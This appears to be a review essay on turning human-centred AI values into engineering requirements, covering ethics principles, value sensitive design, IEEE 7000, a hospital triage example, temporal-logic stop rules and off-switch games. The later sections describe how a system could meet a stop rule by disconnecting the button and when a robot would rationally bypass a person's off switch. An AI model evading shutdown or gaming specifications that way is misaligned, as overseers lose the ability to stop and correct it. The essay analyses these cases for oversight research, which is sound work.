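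Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore reject the usual explanation, that the principles are sound but careless or badly organised people fail to carry them out. An investigator may give priority to evidence for a prosecution and a support worker to the victim's safety, and both can be sincere. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common such differences are, but they suggest that making engineers care more would not be enough, because people who care still have to agree on what the system should do.

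A third difficulty comes from machine learning. A programmer can write out the rule for calculating a monthly repayment and check the software against it, but nobody writes the rule a learned model uses to score an applicant, so engineers have nothing comparable to check the model against. Even the categories can be hard to define. One example in the research that Ahmad and colleagues reviewed is "pedestrian", for a self-driving car, which may or may not include someone pushing a bicycle or a child on a scooter. The difficulty that participants in their survey reported most often, 17 times, was that it is unclear what AI models can and cannot do.

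This is a weaker excuse than it seems. Civil engineers can state the load a bridge must bear even though they cannot predict every lorry that will cross it. The bank can likewise limit how often the program wrongly refuses people without predicting whom it will refuse, though it may have to revise the limit after a first trial.

Often nobody is responsible for meeting the requirement. Suppose the bank's compliance officer writes that applicants must be able to contest a refusal, and assumes that the data scientists will implement this. The data scientists think it is the job of whoever designs the letters. The designer would like to include the reasons for each refusal, but the model does not produce any. All of them have done what they took to be their jobs, but the applicant still does not get the reasons needed to contest the refusal.

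Deng and colleagues found this confusion in many studies. Managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn general goals into something engineers could build, and engineers had not been trained to explain test results to them. More companies now employ specialists in responsible AI to do this work, but their teams are often badly understaffed. Having specialists may also make it easier for everyone else to ignore responsible AI, as most people did at the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed. Coding agents do not remove the problem, since somebody still has to put the requirement in their instructions.

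Finally, companies can measure speed much more easily than they can measure people's control. The bank knows how many applications the program handles each day and how long each takes, but probably not how often an officer had a realistic chance to overrule the program. An engineer who saves 30 seconds per application can prove it to her manager, but if she spends a month making refusals easier to contest, the main result she can show is a delay. Similarly, the maker of a chatbot can count the minutes people spend with it, but can't easily measure whether they still make their own decisions.

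Companies can change some of this by changing how they evaluate staff. Deng and colleagues report that some companies have made good documentation a performance measure, and that this motivated people to keep documenting despite the effort. This is encouraging, but a team can document a system thoroughly and still give its users no control over it.

### The comparison with medicine

Some of these obstacles may come from the kind of occupation AI development is. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or similar statements for AI, and that many of these statements resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. He argued that principles work in medicine because of four things AI development lacks.

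The first difference is that doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that sells a mortgage program owes its main duty to its shareholders, and the mortgage applicant is not its customer. Second, medicine has a long professional history, with detailed norms about what a good doctor does, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their work affects. Third, ethics committees, professional boards and precedents turn medical principles into everyday practice, while AI development has no comparable methods proven to work in companies. The last difference is accountability. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working.

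Mittelstadt supports the last point with research on codes of ethics. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis covering other occupations found that codes had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

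Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals and drug companies need money too, but argues that strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients' interests for it. This contrast with AI was stronger in 2019 than it is now. The EU has since passed the AI Act, and practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used existing or expected laws to persuade their managers to invest. The Act's delayed duties on high-risk systems will supply some of the missing accountability, but they will not make the mortgage program's supplier put the applicant's interests first.

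Another reply is that medicine did not begin with these advantages. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic, and respect for patients' autonomy grew much later. Some of the most important American rules on research ethics followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Defenders of principles argue that stating a vague ideal can help change a profession's culture, and that rules work better once the culture has changed. For example, a doctor who believes in autonomy will check that a patient understands the operation, while one who thinks that doctors know best may only want a signature on the consent form.

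The teams that ignored their templates or filled them in afterwards were much like the second doctor. Their behaviour supports the claim that rules need a receptive culture, but it also shows that publishing principles does not create one. Nahar and colleagues had more success with vivid, surprising stories about harm that a practitioner's own system might cause. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones. This result does not show whether the interest lasts or changes what anyone builds.

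Most of these replies are compatible with Mittelstadt's title, which says only that principles cannot *guarantee* ethical AI. His remedies include licensing developers of high-risk systems. He also wants ethics to cover businesses as well as individuals, because developers can do only what their employers allow.

### Who can change the system after launch?

Employers also decide what happens once a system is in use. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) calls for "keeping the organization in the loop". One of his examples is a German car maker's chassis division, with about 1,500 staff, that was introducing software to warn of machine failures when sensor readings crossed thresholds. Early tests produced many false alarms, and an operator had to inspect the machine each time.

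Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the warnings, partly because they feared that operators would change the thresholds to give themselves less work. Operators worried that the key users would be too far from the machines to judge. Under the alternative, operators would make provisional changes at once, and a team of operators, foremen and workshop specialists would decide which to keep. Both arrangements could use the same software and screens, so a designer who looked only at the interface would miss the difference. Herrmann considers the second more human-centred, but concedes that it may lead to informal decisions that managers cannot follow. That would also make it harder to trace a bad outcome to anyone.

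In either case, staff need more than permission to contest an output. Herrmann argues that they must also know colleagues and supervisors will appreciate a challenge. Other people also have to understand the decision. For example, if an operator dismisses an alarm, the service team needs to know why.

Herrmann's second case, a pump manufacturer, shows how an organisation can learn from a model's output. Machine learning flags unusual readings from customers' pumps, and technicians and data analysts work out the causes together, learning about each other's fields as they do. They then add a rule to an older, simpler program, whose alarms they can explain. But other departments receive these lessons through a formal reporting system, and he thinks a freer exchange would help the people who design the pumps.

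These cases are more useful for raising questions than for answering them. Herrmann interviewed four people at the car maker about a project that was still taking shape. He acknowledges that his recommended patterns lack empirical support and that he offers no way to measure how human-centred the results are.

The bank would face the same choices. Suppose a loan officer reverses ten of the program's refusals of self-employed applicants in a month. If the bank records this only in the applicants' files, the program will probably keep making the same mistake. Somebody has to collect the reversals, find out whether the officer was right, and have the authority to get the program changed. If only the supplier can retrain it, the bank needs to secure the right to have it changed before signing the contract.

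## How does a value become a requirement that engineers can build to?

A contract binds the supplier only to what the bank writes in it, so somebody has to turn each value into statements a tester can check. A team can combine several published methods for doing this.

The overall cycle of work comes from ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), better known as ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design. It has four activities:

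1. Understand and specify the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. The bank would watch loan officers at work and notice that the phone interrupts them every few minutes.
2. Specify the user requirements, and settle any trade-offs between them.
3. Produce design solutions, starting with sketches and ending with working software.
4. Evaluate the designs against the requirements, with real users, and keep monitoring after release.

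The team repeats these activities until the design meets the requirements. According to the standard, nobody can specify at the start every detail of how people will interact with a system, because many needs emerge only when users react to a possible solution. For example, an officer may not realise that she needs a payslip's date until a prototype leaves it out.

The 2019 edition made only minor changes to the 2010 edition, and ISO confirmed it in 2025, so it is still current. Piest, Iacob and Wouterse adapted the cycle for augmented intelligence in *Conceptualizing Intelligence Amplification in Human-Centred AI Applications Using the Design Canvas* (2023), which provides a one-page worksheet where a team writes, among other things, which of the user's mental abilities the software should enhance.

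The standard mainly concerns usability, which it defines as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can achieve particular goals. Under the standard, designers should also consider other people the system affects. But a program that suits the officer can still treat applicants unfairly, so a team needs a way to bring in values other than usability.

### From a value to a norm to a requirement

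Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1980s, is the best-known way to turn a value into a requirement. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) describes three kinds of investigation that a team carries out repeatedly. In one of its cases, the value is informed consent and the technology is cookies, the small files that websites store on people's computers. The conceptual investigation defines informed consent, the empirical one finds out what people understand about cookies, and the technical one examines what the browser lets users see and refuse.

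The approach covers indirect stakeholders, such as the mortgage applicant, as well as people who use the system. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, warns designers not to accept every value that stakeholders express. For example, some people think it important to treat people of another race or sex differently, but their view does not justify designing a system to discriminate.

In 2013 van de Poel proposed a "values hierarchy" for turning values into requirements, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. For example, one norm based on the value of animal welfare is that hens should have enough living space, and a requirement would state the minimum floor area per hen. Designers can work downwards by asking what a value implies in a particular setting, or upwards by asking what a requirement is for. Working upwards is useful for existing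 software because it can uncover values that nobody wrote down.

Before working downwards, the team has to decide what it means by the value. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy, each of which would lead to a different health app:

- If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible and delete it after a while.
- If it means control, the app needs a screen where users choose who sees which data and can change their minds.
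- If it means that information should flow only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers have to establish those expectations first and build them in.

Designers cannot deduce norms and requirements from a value alone. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, describes the process as translation. It translates autonomy into a norm against steering users' decisions, and then into requirements such as always revealing the available options and showing the pros and cons of each. Another designer could object that a farmer shown 40 options is less able to choose for himself, and the meaning of "autonomy" would not settle the disagreement.

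### Keeping track of where a requirement came from

In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) complain that value sensitive design lacks a process strict enough for a company to follow consistently. They prefer IEEE 7000, a standard they both helped write. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published the standard (IEEE, 2021) and still listed it as active in September 2025, with no revision under way. ISO adopted the same text in 2022 as *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). The standard has five processes: a team explores how and where the system will operate, elicits and ranks values, defines ethical requirements, designs the system to reduce the risk of not meeting them, and manages transparency throughout.

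To elicit values, the team and a broad group of stakeholders consider three questions drawn from moral philosophy. They ask what good and harm the system would do if many people used it, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which principles the team members consider so important that they want society to preserve them. They are not supposed to start from a published list. In one exercise, students analysed an app that would track older customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had read a list of principles named privacy as the main issue. Others skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to customers, and concluded that getting help mattered most. Because the groups differed both in reading the list and in visiting the shop, the exercise cannot show that the list caused the difference, but the students who visited clearly found something that was not on the list.

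It would be worrying if helpfulness then outranked privacy, because a customer who is glad of help today may not think about who will hold her data next year. The standard partly guards against this by requiring the executives and stakeholder representatives who rank the values to take existing ethical guidelines into account. Spiekermann and Winkler also expect legal commitments to move privacy up the ranking.

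The team then derives requirements from each value. In the shop, helpfulness might mean quick access to staff. An "ethical value requirement" makes this precise, for example that a shop assistant must reach the customer within two minutes of a call. The app might meet this requirement with a big green help button. The team also asks what could prevent this, such as a lost signal, and adds a technical measure against it. It numbers each step from value to feature in a Value Register, so that an engineer can trace why the button exists years later. Some requirements are not technical. For example, the shop must employ enough assistants to answer the calls.

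The evidence for the method comes mostly from the people who developed it. In their case studies, students found 54 potential harms and 63 benefits of a telemedicine platform, and the chief technology officer of a UNICEF platform said he would definitely use the method again. Spiekermann and Winkler report that it detects ten times as many harms as ordinary development, but finding more harms does not establish that the finished product is better. They also found that managers are less willing to change course once they have fixed the purpose of the business. The method can still be useful for diagnosing an existing product. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) used it to identify which values a career-counselling chatbot undermined and which features were responsible.

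### A catalogue for AI

AI systems raise questions about models and training data that general standards do not cover in detail. *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) presents RE4HCAI, a framework built for this purpose by the team that surveyed 29 practitioners about their requirements. It is organised into the same six areas as their survey, with a catalogue of questions for each.

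| Area | Examples of what a team has to specify |
|---|---|
| User needs | Who the users are, whether AI can help them, and whether to automate or augment |
| Model needs | Whether accuracy or explainability comes first, and whether the model keeps learning in use |
| Data needs | How much data, from where, of what quality, and who is missing from it |
| Feedback and user control | When users take control, what they can dismiss, and how their feedback changes the model |
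| Explainability and trust | The AI's limits, how to show its confidence, and how to prevent excessive trust |
| Errors and failure | Likely sources of error, what is at stake, and how users can fix mistakes |

Some of the questions expose value judgements that look like technical choices. Suppose 10 of 100 mortgage files contain a forged payslip, and a program flags 15 files, of which nine are forged. Its recall, the share of forgeries that it finds, is 9/10 or 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged files that are forged, is 9/15 or 60 per cent. If the engineers make the program more cautious about flagging, precision will probably rise and recall fall. Fewer honest applicants would then be investigated, but the bank would lend to more fraudsters. Under the catalogue, the team writes down what each kind of error would do before choosing how cautious to make the program.

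The framework also includes a modelling language, a set of symbols for drawing the requirements. One diagram shows the main goal in an oval, connected to the six areas. Others show each area in detail, with dashed squares for needs, long hexagons for tasks, octagons for trade-offs and yellow rectangles for limitations. Ahmad and colleagues invented their own symbols because the most popular diagrams in software engineering are poor at showing qualities such as fairness, and people who are not software engineers find the main alternative hard to learn.

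They tried the framework on one project, software that sharpens 360-degree videos for virtual-reality headsets. In four sessions totalling about eleven and a half hours, they went through the catalogue with the machine-learning expert who had built the software. The original plan was mostly technical. The sessions revealed that the software might work less well on videos with a lot of movement, and that nobody had planned to ask viewers whether the result looked better. The expert decided to use viewers' ratings in future work.

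Some requirements were clear from the start, including who the viewers were and that the resolution should increase fourfold. But the team could not have known before training the model how much processing time and hardware it would need, that memory would limit it to 20 frames per clip, or that the first collection of videos was too small and too uniform. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that teams should write requirements for AI in repeated rounds.

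That conclusion is plausible, but the case is a poor test of the framework as a whole. It involved a single expert, who became a co-author of the paper, and there was time for only the first three areas. Nobody tried the questions on user control, explanation or errors. Those questions would have suited this project poorly anyway, because the software improves videos automatically and viewers do not know that it uses AI.

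### An example: "the nurse stays in control"

What control requires is easier to see in an emergency department. The following example and its numbers are invented and are not medical advice.

A hospital sees 200 emergency patients a day, and up to 20 in the busiest hour. A triage nurse assesses each one on arrival and decides how urgently they need a doctor. The hospital wants to buy an AI system that reads patients' symptoms, vital signs and medical records and ranks everyone in the waiting room. The hospital has promised its staff that "the nurse stays in control".

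The hospital first has to decide what control means. If control means only that the nurse can veto the ranking, a button is enough. If it means that her own judgement affects who goes first, she also needs information, time and the ability to notice mistakes. The hospital chooses the second meaning and derives five norms from it, each of which then becomes a requirement. The norms are that the nurse can change the order in time to matter, knows what the ranking is based on, notices dangerous mistakes, has time to think, and can carry on without the AI.

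| Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse can move any patient up or down | Time from her first tap until every screen shows the new order | 10 seconds or less in 95% of attempts | 20 nurses make 10 changes each in a simulated busy shift | Supplier's software lead |
| Each ranking shows its main reasons and any missing or old readings | Share of rankings for which nurses can say what the AI did not know | At least 90% | Nurses look at 30 rankings each, for a few seconds at a time | Supplier's interface designer |
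| Nurses catch dangerous mistakes | Share of planted errors they correct, and share of correct rankings they change | At least 90%, and at most 10% | Simulated shifts with 2,000 patients and 200 planted errors | Head of emergency nursing |
| Nurses have time to judge | Nursing minutes available per arrival | At least 3 minutes in 95% of hours | Monthly comparison of the rota with arrivals | Hospital operations manager |
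| The department can work without the AI | Time to switch to the nurses' own list, and patients missing from it | 60 seconds or less, and none missing | Unannounced monthly drill | Hospital IT manager |

A planted error is a simulated patient whom the testers have deliberately ranked much too low. The requirement about catching these errors needs both its minimum for errors caught and its limit on changing correct rankings. Without that limit, a nurse who treated everybody as urgent would catch every planted error, and the ranking would be useless.

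The number of errors in the test matters too. If nurses caught 18 out of 20, the result would be 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. If they caught 180 out of 200, the range would narrow to roughly 85 to 94 per cent. So the hospital has to decide whether to require a test result of 90 per cent or strong evidence that the true rate is at least that high.

The requirement about time concerns staffing, like the one about assistants in the fashion shop, so improving the software cannot make up for leaving it out. At 20 arrivals an hour, spending three minutes on each takes up all of one nurse's time, and the hospital needs a second nurse for any other work she has.

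Requirements can also contradict each other. Suppose the hospital adds a safety rule that patients with signs of a stroke must stay in the top three places. This conflicts with the nurse's freedom to move any patient. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) shows how software can find such conflicts before anyone builds the system. Its method translates each value into something more concrete, such as autonomy into consent, and then into rules with time limits. In one example, wearable sensors monitor a patient's health. One rule stops outdoor monitoring when the patient limits her consent, while another requires monitoring that has started to continue. If she limits her consent while she is out, the system cannot follow both rules. The tool identifies the two rules, and people then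 have to decide what should happen.

Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with such a conflict. Designers can weigh the values against each other on one scale, set a minimum for each, reinterpret one, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. The hospital could let the nurse move a stroke patient down but alert a colleague when she does. This keeps the decision with the nurse and adds a check on a potentially fatal mistake.

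### Who sets the threshold?

Suppose the AI ranks one patient in 100 dangerously low, which is two a day. If nurses catch 90 per cent of these mistakes, they miss one patient every five days. If they catch 95 per cent, they miss one every ten days, but reaching that rate might take an extra nurse on every shift. An engineer can do this calculation, but her training does not qualify her to decide how many missed patients justify paying for the extra nurses.

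The supplier benefits from a low threshold, and so does the head of nursing if the hospital judges her by the result. It would be better for the medical director to set the number with nurses and patients' representatives, and to record the reasons. IEEE 7000 similarly calls for leaders to accept responsibility for the priorities they choose. Yet Van de Poel points out that negotiated compromises tend to favour powerful and visible stakeholders. Patients who arrive unconscious, or who cannot explain their symptoms in the local language, are unlikely to take part in the negotiation. The hospital could protect them by requiring nurses to catch 90 per cent of the planted errors in these patients' cases as well as overall.

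Turning the original promise into requirements loses some of it, whoever sets the numbers. An experienced nurse may notice that a quiet woman seems afraid of the man who brought her in. Testers can plant only the mistakes they think of, and they will probably think of low blood pressure before they think of a case like this. The nurses may also have taken the promise to mean that their work would stay interesting, which none of the five requirements covers. The hospital should list such omissions next to the requirements, so that nobody later mistakes the table for the whole promise.

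### Meeting the requirement but defeating the value

The system could pass every test and still leave nurses with less control than before. If a manager started circulating a weekly list of the nurses who change the ranking most often, nurses might become reluctant to change it, even though the order would still update within ten seconds, as required.

The test for planted errors can mislead as well. The hospital would need 20,000 simulated patients to plant 200 errors at the real rate of one in 100. It uses 2,000 instead, which makes mistakes ten times as common as on the ward. Nurses who see mistakes that often and know they are being tested will probably be more alert than at the end of a night shift.

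ISO distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what people need where they will use it. The triage system could pass verification but fail validation. According to Van de Poel, there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embodies its intended values.

Sometimes the problem is the job itself. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot supervise an AI that processes more data than they can and uses a model they do not understand. Better AI makes supervision harder because its mistakes are less obvious. A better interface cannot make an impossible job doable, so the researchers propose that designers first study how people actually do the work, then decide what the person and the AI will each do, and only then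 design the screen. In the second step, designers check whether the person will keep using the knowledge the job requires and have chances to learn more.

They illustrate this with an imaginary company that plans heating and ventilation systems. If AI analysed all the data from past projects, the planners would lose the understanding they need to choose a system, so in the final design people do the analysis themselves. To choose a system, the planner proposes options and the AI gives evidence for and against each. Similarly, the triage nurse would record her own view of a patient's urgency, and the AI would then list the evidence for and against it. This might protect her judgement better than a faster override would, but it would also take up some of her three minutes. Zinsli and colleagues are still evaluating their method.

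### Why the specification has to change in use

The hospital cannot know before a trial which readings will most often be missing, or whether ten seconds is fast enough when three ambulances arrive together. Other problems appear only after launch. Van de Poel gives the example of energy-saving products, which are cheaper to run, so people use them more and cancel out the saving. Similarly, if the ranking speeds up triage, managers may cut the number of nurses, leaving the rest with no more time to think than before.

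People's understanding of a value can change too. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people feel their privacy was threatened even when it was not recording. Designers who had thought of privacy only as control over data then had to consider that people also want privacy in the space around them. Patients might likewise come to care about being able to question their place in the queue, which the hospital's five requirements do not cover.

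*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* extends value sensitive design over the whole life of an AI system, so that designers monitor its unintended effects and redesign it if necessary. The hospital could review its requirements after every update to the AI, after any serious incident, and at least once a year. It should not relax a threshold merely because the system failed to meet it. Anyone who proposes a lower threshold should have to give a reason, and the people who set the original one should have to agree.

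There can be good reasons to lower the threshold. Suppose an update reduces the AI's dangerous mistakes from two a day to one every 14 days. Nurses see so few that they get worse at spotting them, and in the next test they catch only half. The system fails its requirement, but even if nurses missed every remaining mistake, they would miss one every 14 days instead of one every five. If the hospital wanted nurses to catch mistakes only to protect patients from this kind of mistake, it could lower the threshold. If it also wanted them to cope when the AI fails in some new way, it should keep the threshold and give them more practice.

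## Can human control be specified mathematically?

Tests like the hospital's planted errors cover only the cases somebody tries, while a proof can cover every case, but only if the requirement is first stated mathematically. Researchers have tried to state human control this way using two approaches. Some write rules that a system must obey, such as halting on request, and check the system against them. Others design the system's goal so that letting people stop it is the best way to achieve it.

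### An agent that people can interrupt

*On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) aims to connect the European Commission's broad guidelines to things engineers build. It begins with an agent-environment pair, written (**Ag**, **Env**). **Ag** is the series of states the AI system passes through, and **Env** is the series of states of everything outside it, including people. For the bank's mortgage program, **Env** covers the loan officer, the applicant and the housing market. The program has direct access to its own state but can only partly observe the environment.

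They then define what passes between the two:

- Observations are the data the agent acquires through its sensors, which include keyboards and uploaded files. In symbols, Obs*ₜ* ~ Pr(· | State(**Env**)*ₜ*, State(**Ag**)*ₜ*). This means that the observation at time *t* depends, with some randomness, on the states of the environment and the agent at that time. A payslip is evidence of income, for example, but it may be out of date.
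- Actions are what the agent can do to its environment. Each action *a* has effects, **Eff**(*a*), that are directly relevant to the people there. Calculating a score is not an action, because it changes only the program. Showing the score to the officer is one, because it changes what she knows.
- An explanation represents the agent's reason for an action in a form that its recipient finds intelligible, understandable and acceptable.
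- A formal requirement is an expression in logic or mathematics that gives an unambiguous test of whether an agent-environment pair meets it.

A human-centred agent must also never be fully autonomous. People must always be able to intervene, so the agent's observations must include signals that a person wants to interrupt it. A mortgage program that accepted no input while it sent out refusals overnight would fail this condition, however accurate it was. But a program could detect every request to stop and still carry on, so engineers also need a rule for what it does after detecting one.

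### Writing the stop rule

Temporal logic is a mathematical language for statements about what happens when. In it, the rule "whenever a stop is requested, the system halts within two seconds" becomes

G(stop → F[0,2] halted).

| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| stop | True at any moment when someone is requesting a stop |
| halted | True at any moment when the system is at rest |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true as well |
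| F[0,2] | At some moment between 0 and 2 seconds from now |
| G | At every moment while the system runs |

When someone requests a stop at second 5, the system satisfies the rule if it is at rest by second 6.4 but violates it if it takes until second 7.5. Stopping in time for a thousand earlier requests would not change that.

Writing the rule this exactly also exposes its loopholes. For example, a system satisfies the rule if it halts for a tenth of a second and then carries on. An engineer can close this loophole by replacing "halted" with "halted W restart", where W means the system stays halted until someone restarts it, or for ever if nobody does.

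The other, more worrying loophole is that a statement with an arrow counts as true whenever its left side is false. If "stop" refers to the signal from a button, a system can satisfy the rule by disconnecting the button, because no signal ever arrives. The specification therefore needs another rule, such as G connected, which requires the button to work at every moment.

### From a hazard to a formula

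In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) expressed the requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed in mathematical logic. An earlier analysis of what could go wrong had produced 146 requirements in ordinary English. The researchers rewrote them in FRETISH, a restricted form of English that a NASA tool called FRET translates into temporal logic.

One hazard was that the user gets in the robot's way. The original advice was to track the user's position, alert her at a set boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, so a builder could follow it and leave out the emergency stop. Chakraborty and colleagues split the advice into three requirements. The robot must pause and remind the user to keep still when it detects a potential collision, alert her when she moves outside its operating range, and make an emergency stop when it detects a collision risk. The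 requirement to pause was identical to one from a different stage of dressing. After the splitting and merging, 117 different formal requirements remained.

Vague words in the requirements had to be replaced with numbers. Corrective action "in a timely manner" became corrective action "within 30 seconds", which has nearly the same form as the stop rule, with F[0,30] in place of F[0,2]. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. An expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory supplied these figures, and clarifying the requirements took about ten hours of discussion. Thirty seconds could be far too long for someone whose arm is caught in a sleeve. The logic can't reveal that, but a carer can object to "30 seconds" more easily than to "timely".

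The researchers then used FRET to check whether any robot could obey all the requirements in a category at once. They found a conflict between one rule that required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately and two others that required it to use several channels of communication before confirming, if the spoken command was incomplete or the background noise was too loud. The researchers propose a correction but do not report whether it resolved every conflict. The checks also showed that four of the six categories lacked assumptions about the robot's starting state. The tool had to drop the probabilities before checking, and some checks ran out of time.

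Translating a requirement into a formula can also lose part of it. The robot was supposed to listen for the user's speech while it gave audio feedback, and to stop the audio if she spoke. Both duties became the same formula, which describes what happens once the robot detects speech. A robot without a microphone would satisfy it because it never detects speech, just as a system with a disconnected button satisfies the stop rule.

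All these checks compared the requirements with one another, and Chakraborty and colleagues leave checking the robot itself to future work. In their logic, "immediately" means at the same step of an idealised clock, so somebody still has to measure how long the motors take to stop.

### What a proof has to assume about people

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) explains that proving a system obeys a rule takes three inputs: a model of the system, *S*; a model of its environment, *E*; and the property to prove, Φ (phi). A verification program then answers yes or no. If the answer is no, the program usually gives a counterexample, which is a sequence of events in which the system breaks the rule.

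Machine learning makes both *S* and Φ difficult to specify, partly because categories such as "pedestrian" are hard to define. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the part that learns. The rule that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object applies whatever its neural network does, and so does the stop rule.

*E* is harder to specify because it includes people. Suppose a car halts within two seconds of the driver pressing a button, and must halt within five seconds of a fault to avoid a crash. The driver then has three seconds to notice the fault and press the button. If *E* allows her to do anything, the verification program will find a counterexample in which she never presses it, and the engineer will learn very little. If *E* assumes that she always presses it within three seconds, the program can prove that the car will halt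 in time, but the proof does not cover a driver who fails to react, as some people did in the Volvo experiment. Engineers can instead learn a model of drivers from data, but its predictions depend on the amount and quality of that data.

Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers identify the assumptions a proof depends on and have the system check that they hold while it runs. The car could track whether the driver is watching the road, and slow down if she is not. This is sensible, but a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report from a series of American workshops, similarly warns that an assurance is useful only in its intended context, and that coordination between a system and its operator can itself cause failures.

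### Building deference into the goal

An engineer can prove that a simple stop circuit works. It is harder to rule out every way a capable AI agent might prevent someone from using it. An agent might have a reason to do so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that an agent can't achieve its goal once it is off.

Assistance games are an attempt to remove this reason. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe them as games in which a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one payoff, which depends on a goal that only the person knows at first. The payoff at each step is

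*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ),

where *s* is the state of the environment, *a*ᴴ is the person's action, *a*ᴿ is the assistant's action and θ (theta) is the person's goal. The assistant cannot observe θ, so it estimates the goal from what the person does and chooses actions with the highest expected total payoff. Chatbot makers commonly train on human ratings instead, which can reward a system for fooling the people who rate it. In an assistance game, fooling the person brings no reward in itself, because the payoff depends on the real goal.

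Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft, where the houses had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. When the assistant made the walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from 71 to 80 per cent and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with it. This is good evidence that the method works beyond toy problems, but a computer could score each block against an exact plan of the house, and most human goals have no such plan.

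### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person's off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is, meaning that its program assigns probabilities to the action's possible values.

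Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −6 to the person, with equal probability.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait for a judge who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −6*e* | 5 − 8*e* |

A perfect judge allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad. Waiting for her decision is worth 3 more on average than acting at once, because her veto prevents a loss of 6 half the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly and the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, waiting is always the robot's best choice, so disabling the switch would make it worse at achieving its own goal.

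However, the judge may make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*e*. This is greater than 2 only when *e* is below 0.375, so a robot facing a judge who is wrong 40 per cent of the time does better by ignoring her. Ignoring a person may be right in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to nursery school with no one else on board, and say it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

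The same calculation also works against competent judges as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, waiting beats acting at once only if

*e* < 6(1 − *p*)/(6 + 4*p*).

When *p* is 0.5, this gives 0.375 again. When *p* is 0.9, the judge must be wrong less than 6.25 per cent of the time, and when *p* is 0.99, less than about 0.6 per cent. The loan officer faced the same problem when overriding the program, since she had to be more discerning as it became more accurate. Programming the robot to be less confident than its evidence warrants would make it defer more, but also make it less useful.

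These sums assume that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, whereas the original model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original model's assumptions about errors and beliefs typically unrealistic, and extends the result to any pattern of errors or beliefs.

### What the game leaves out

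The game has only one decision and no penalty for asking. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that its action is good, even a perfect veto is worth only 0.01 × 6, or 0.06, so a small penalty for taking up the person's time would make it stop asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for asking and for overseeing. *The Oversight Game* (2025) focuses on when to use limited oversight and does not require the AI to be uncertain about what people want.

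The person in the original game also knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files, which suits either an old or a new version of the user's operating system. The user knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

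| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

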